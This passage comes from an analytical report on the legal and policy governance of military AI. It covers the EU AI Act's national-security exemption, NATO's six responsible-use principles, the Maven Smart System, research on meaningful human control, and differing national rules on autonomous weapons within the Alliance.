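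The military exemption less clearly covers a model trained only for an army, because Article 2(3) and recital 24 refer to AI "systems", which the Act distinguishes from models. A court would probably still treat such a model as exempt, since the reasons for the exemption apply equally to it.

### The legal objection and its limits

Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about governments making telecom companies keep data on their customers, the court held that national security activities fall outside EU law only if the state acts alone. If a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies. The AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it includes the private contractors that the court had kept within EU law. The court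 bases its rulings on the treaties, which rank above any regulation, so a future judgment could narrow the exclusion.

This objection is fairly weak for military systems. An army that buys targeting software imposes no duty on the seller comparable to storing everybody's phone records. The court was also deciding whether governments could escape existing EU rules. It did not rule that the EU must regulate everything the treaties allow, and the Parliament and the Council may choose to make a new law narrower. The objection is stronger for intelligence agencies, which often depend on data that telecom and internet companies collect.

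Civil society groups object more to how governments might use the exemption. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology criticised it in 2024, Verfassungsblog reports. They fear that a government could invoke national security to use intrusive AI in areas such as border control. Member states have no common definition of national security, and the court's definition is hard to apply in advance. It distinguishes a serious threat that is present or foreseeable from the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder, and a company putting a program on the market cannot know which of these its customer will face.

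The word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) partly addresses this fear, since the Act still covers a program that the border police also use for ordinary policing. But the Act can't be enforced unless someone finds out about that use, and secrecy makes this difficult. Defenders of the exemption can fairly argue that an army cannot open classified targeting software to civilian inspectors. That argument is much stronger for a missile's seeker than for a camera system at a border.

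### What law still applies to an excluded weapon

A weapon outside the AI Act still has to comply with the law of war. All 27 EU members have accepted the 1977 protocol that requires weapons reviews, so each must examine the drone program before using it. No EU body checks these national reviews.

EU data protection law may also apply. It too exempts national security, but Verfassungsblog argues that the court's rulings limit this exemption to purely governmental work. If a program identifies individuals using phone records from a telecom company, data protection law would cover that processing, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would therefore apply as well. A program that recognises only howitzers may process no personal data, but anyone developing it with Defence Fund money must still respect the Charter, because the fund's regulation requires this of every project.

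The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member separately from EU law, has no general exemption for national security. Victims can sue a state under it, although judges have disagreed about how far it applies to active fighting abroad. The Council of Europe's newer convention on AI exempts national security but reaffirms governments' existing human rights obligations. EU members that belong to NATO have also made a political commitment to its 2021 principles.

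## NATO's principles, its autonomy plan and AI in its command system, 2021 to 2026

NATO adopted its first strategy on artificial intelligence in October 2021. Its public summary sets out six Principles of Responsible Use, which NATO and the individual Allies commit to following in every type of AI application they develop or consider deploying. Unlike the UN experts' draft, the principles therefore apply to a program that ranks targets as well as to a weapon.

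NATO's principles are a political commitment. NATO describes them as "a baseline for Allies", notes that some Allies already had their own, and says the NATO principles change no existing obligation. Several of the NATO principles closely follow ones the Pentagon adopted for itself in 2020, so the United States gave up little by agreeing.

### The six principles applied to one weapon

The loitering munition that the brigade commander could send to search for howitzers might recognise them with software trained on thousands of photographs.

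| Principle | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Makers and users comply with national and international law, including the law of war | Which treaties apply, since the Allies have not all accepted the same ones |
| Responsibility and accountability | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", and clear human responsibility | Whether anyone must approve the howitzer as a target |
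| Explainability and traceability | Reviewers can examine how the software works and where its data came from | How much the crew must understand |
| Reliability | A well-defined use, with testing for that use throughout the munition's life | The acceptable rate of error |
| Governability | "Appropriate" interaction with humans, and ways to detect unintended effects and respond to a malfunction | How quickly, and whether a person must be able to do it |
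| Bias mitigation | Active steps to reduce unintended bias in the software and its data | How much bias may remain |

Reliability probably constrains the brigade most. If the makers tested the munition against guns in open farmland in summer, a commander who sends it over a snow-covered town is putting it to a use they did not test. Bias matters too. NATO's summary gives gender and ethnicity as examples, but this munition is more likely to mistake lorries under camouflage nets for guns because its training photographs contained few such lorries.

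The responsibility principle resembles the American standard of human judgment, but it is looser. NATO's wording doesn't mention the use of force, and it applies to development as well as use. A commander who chose the area for a munition to search, limited the search to half an hour and checked for civilians beforehand has presumably shown judgment and care, and it is clear who is responsible. The principle doesn't require anyone to look at a target, such as a howitzer, before the munition hits it.

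Of NATO's principles, governability comes closest to prohibiting something. It requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system when it shows "unintended behaviour", which a munition that nobody could stop, and that could not stop itself, would seem to lack. But the requirement does not cover a munition that behaves as its makers intended, such as one that correctly identifies a howitzer and dives just as a family takes shelter beside it. The principle also requires an ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", which might cover the family, though the brigade that launched the munition could argue that it met this requirement by checking the area beforehand. The European Parliament's 2021 resolution was stricter, calling for a person to be able to halt a military AI system at all times.

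The difference matters in practice when the enemy jams the radio link. The crew can then no longer call the munition back, so the Parliament's requirement is not met. NATO's wording does not require a person to deactivate the weapon, so software that aborts the attack when something goes wrong might satisfy it.

### The Review Board and the autonomy plan

In October 2022, NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice, and adopted an Autonomy Implementation Plan.

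Each Ally nominates one member of the board, who may come from government, universities, business or civil society. According to NATO, one of the board's main tasks is to write a certification standard for responsible AI. The standard will cover how an organisation develops and checks its AI, rather than how well a particular munition tells guns from lorries. NATO's own commands and agencies must comply with the standard once the board issues it, and the people running their AI projects periodically assess themselves against the six principles. Allies can choose whether to adopt the board's recommendations.

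The compulsory part of this system mostly affects software that NATO buys for its own headquarters. It hardly affects weapons, because the Allies own almost all the weapons in a NATO operation. The board's published remit gives it no veto even over the headquarters software, whereas the European Commission must reject a Defence Fund proposal that it finds ethically unacceptable. NATO also tells the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

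NATO's public position on LAWS is one paragraph in the Autonomy Implementation Plan. In it, NATO commits to align with the CCW's 2019 guiding principles and restates two of them: that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, and that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with LAWS. The paragraph does not repeat the principles on human responsibility and human–machine interaction, though the commitment to align covers them. It also does not support a ban or the two-tier approach that France and Germany were already promoting. Thirty governments had to agree on the text, and some did not want new law.

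Most of the plan is about bringing autonomous systems into service. NATO wants Allies to deploy "systems of systems" together and to use exercises to speed up deployment at scale. It also wants the public to trust the Alliance with this technology, and it warns that adversaries may use disinformation to create distrust.

The plan extends the six principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", a phrase that may exclude autonomous weapons that do not use AI. The Harpy, for example, can find its target radars without anything that NATO would call AI. The six principles might therefore not cover the Harpy, which chooses its own targets, even though they cover a program that sorts photographs for an analyst. The CCW principles would still apply to the Harpy because they concern autonomy in weapons, whatever technology produces it.

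### The revised strategy of July 2024

NATO revised its 2021 AI strategy less than three years later, mainly because of generative AI. It now considered it "vital" to use such technologies "as soon as possible" where applicable. The 2021 strategy had already aimed to "accelerate and mainstream" the adoption of AI, and the six principles stayed the same.

The revision added that Allies are to take "measurable steps" to integrate AI through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which the Alliance sets each of them targets for the forces and equipment it should provide. NATO also wants an Alliance-wide system for testing and validating AI, built on the test centres linked to DIANA, its programme for supporting defence start-ups. These centres should be able to determine whether armed forces can use an AI application safely and in line with the principles.

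Testing could make the reliability principle more specific, for instance by measuring how often the munition confuses a howitzer with a lorry. Testing can't determine how much human judgment is appropriate, which is for governments to decide. The revision calls for measurable steps on adoption but sets no comparable measure for human control.

Neither the 2021 nor the 2024 summary mentions autonomous weapons, though the full strategies may. The 2024 summary lists accountability in teams of humans and machines among the issues that deserve NATO's attention. It also says that responsible adoption should reflect the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI", presumably the March 2024 resolution, which covers only non-military AI.

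### Maven and the approval of targets

NATO's headquarters now use AI to help plan operations and find targets. On 25 March 2025 the Alliance's communications agency, NCIA, finalised the purchase of Maven Smart System NATO from the American company Palantir, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The system is for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. It combines intelligence from many sources, supports targeting and planning, and uses several kinds of AI, including large language models. Maven is therefore a decision-support system that does many of the same tasks as the software in the brigade example, but for much larger commands.

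NATO acquired the Maven Smart System six months after stating the requirement, one of the fastest purchases in its history. A SHAPE representative told Janes that the Allies had agreed to buy it without a competition, and forces from nine member countries were already using it. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), NATO's training headquarters in Norway, calls it the Alliance's first AI-enabled warfighting command and control system. Staff first used it in an exercise in May 2025. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that it reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. NATO's security board has also cleared it for the classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the officer in charge, said this allowed its use for "everything, including exercises, missions, and activities" (Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical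 Operational Capability*).

A commander still formally decides on a strike. NCIA's announcement does not specify what the commander must check before accepting the software's proposal, or how long the check should take. Vice Admiral Morley, quoted by Janes, said NATO was "at the foothills of understanding" what Maven could do, and that AI should enhance decision-making under clear constraints.

The constraints might come from inputs like those planned for a separate project, Next Generation Targeting. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops future capabilities, plans to feed the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds into an automated targeting system. The command promises that human judgment "remains the ultimate authority", and expects the system to "shrink staff sizes" while letting staff track and validate more targets.

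It is hard to keep both promises. If half as many officers validate twice as many targets, each officer has a quarter of the time for each target. That may be acceptable if the software takes over only clerical work, such as copying coordinates between systems. But if it also does the checking, officers will increasingly approve targets they have not examined, and automation bias will make them less likely to notice mistakes.

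### NATO's study of meaningful human control

NATO has researched human control over AI-based systems but has no rule based on that research. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, dated December 2025, presents the findings of a multinational research group. NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The NATO report's title uses the European Parliament's phrase, "meaningful human control", rather than the American one.

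The group identified 17 methods for keeping control, including design guidelines, measures of how well operators understand a situation, and training for whole organisations. It arranged them in a "holistic bowtie model" that connects the individual user and the machine with the organisation and society around them. In this model, an operator's control depends on earlier decisions by others, such as how a ministry wrote the contract or how an army trained its staff. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the group found no universal solution.

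In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, the British government researchers Boardman and McNeish explain the thinking behind this work in more detail. They describe control as the ability to make informed choices in time to influence what an AI system does. An earlier NATO team had divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree: freedom to choose, power to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do.

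These dimensions describe the brigade commander's difficulty better than the six principles do. The commander is free to choose but has little time and little independent understanding of the situation. Boardman and McNeish discuss the term "nominal human control" for cases where a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame. The dimensions could help a test centre detect such cases, but they don't set a minimum, so a government would still have to decide how many seconds are enough.

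The researchers also think that people sometimes cannot supervise a system in real time, because an enemy may jam communications, a ship's defences may have to react too fast, or there may be more machines than people to watch them. The only option then may be to exercise control beforehand, by limiting where and for how long the system operates and what it may do. The American standard already allows something close to this, although the researchers insist that such control is meaningful only if planners anticipate moral and legal complications. Control beforehand would still fall short of the Parliament's 2018 demand for control during deployment.

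### Different national rules in one chain of attack

NATO forces are supposed to fight together, so one Ally's answer to these questions can affect the others. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warned that faster warfare would strain how alliances decide on the use of force. Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has standardised its machines but not the authority under which they act.

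Suppose a Polish drone finds a vehicle, software at a shared headquarters passes on its position, and an American munition attacks it a few seconds later. One Ally may require a person to authorise each attack, while another allows autonomous attacks inside an area a commander has already approved. The six principles require both to have accountable, governable systems, but they do not determine whose rule prevails. The Ally with the stricter rule might learn only afterwards that it had taken part in a strike its own rules forbid. Oktenli identifies three parties that might be responsible: the state whose weapon struck, the state whose sensors found the target, and the commander who configured the network.

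His real example is the difference between Germany and the United States. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to work for an international ban. The American directive allows them under its more flexible standard.

The coalition that wrote the German text left office in 2025, but the policy has largely survived. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) reports that Germany still wants humans to make life-and-death decisions, and that guidelines for its armed forces reject fully autonomous lethal systems. American policy is less settled because the 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review the directive, although Oktenli still described the directive's standard as current at the end of August 2026.

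The German and American policies are closer than Oktenli's comparison suggests. Germany rejects weapons *entirely* without human control, but accepts that the necessary level of control depends on the circumstances and the weapon. A munition that searches for howitzers in a small area for half an hour might be acceptable to both governments. European Allies also differ among themselves. According to the Lieber Institute, the United Kingdom's position closely mirrors the American one, and the Netherlands and various Nordic, Baltic and eastern European Allies also prefer flexible wording. Oktenli's argument requires only two Allies with different rules, however, so he could have used two European ones.

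Allies have long attached national restrictions to the forces they lend to a NATO operation, and commanders plan around them. Oktenli argues that such planning depends on the commander having time to decide. NATO's targeting doctrine is a series of steps with decision points for the commander, and an autonomous chain of attack is meant to move faster than those steps. He concedes that the problem is "not yet a live crisis". Maven leaves commanders time to decide, as long as they insist on taking it.

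Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before joining a shared system. The system would apply the strictest threshold and record which one it used, and disagreements would be rehearsed in exercises. This would reverse the usual effect of consensus in NATO, because the most cautious Ally would determine what a shared weapon could do.

That would protect the cautious government but could endanger other Allies. If one Ally required a person to approve every shot, a shared air defence system might react too slowly to stop a missile aimed at another Ally's troops. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* raises a related danger, that adversaries will look for places where national rules make an alliance hesitate. Separate thresholds for defence against missiles and for attacks on people would reduce the risk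 to other Allies.

The thresholds would also be difficult to write down. A machine can apply a rule such as "no attack without an operator's approval", but it cannot apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" until somebody defines the phrase, which the United States may not want to do. NATO's targeting project has the same problem, because somebody must choose whose legal thresholds to put into the software.

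### The pressure for faster adoption

At their summit in July 2026, NATO leaders announced in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* that they were developing a "transatlantic warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". They also promised investment in uncrewed systems. The declaration does not mention human control or the six principles, but it is short, so the omission is weak evidence that governments have lost interest in either.

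The evidence of a change in Washington is stronger. Eglit, Jermalavičius and Põder (2026) of the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, argue that the second Trump administration set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. They cite a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, which calls for the armed forces to adopt the most advanced AI faster, and a new Pentagon strategy with similar aims. European governments had assumed that weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the agreed principles.

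NATO's consensus rule prevents the United States from rewriting the principles alone, but doesn't force it to follow them. A European army buying an American system can test it and refuse it, provided that the seller allows enough access and an alternative exists.

The Estonian think tank wants European Allies to speed up their own use of military AI, in a "coherent and safe" way, and to build a complete European industry, including advanced models, so that they can fight without American technology. The case for an industry is stronger than the case for speed. A government that controls the software can decide what an operator sees and when an attack must wait for approval, which is much harder with a product it cannot change. But European developers working to tight deadlines would be as tempted as American ones to shorten testing. European control is also partly theoretical for now. According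 to the Lieber Institute, even Europe's flagship combat aircraft projects rely heavily on American cloud services and software, and NATO's own command system comes from Palantir.
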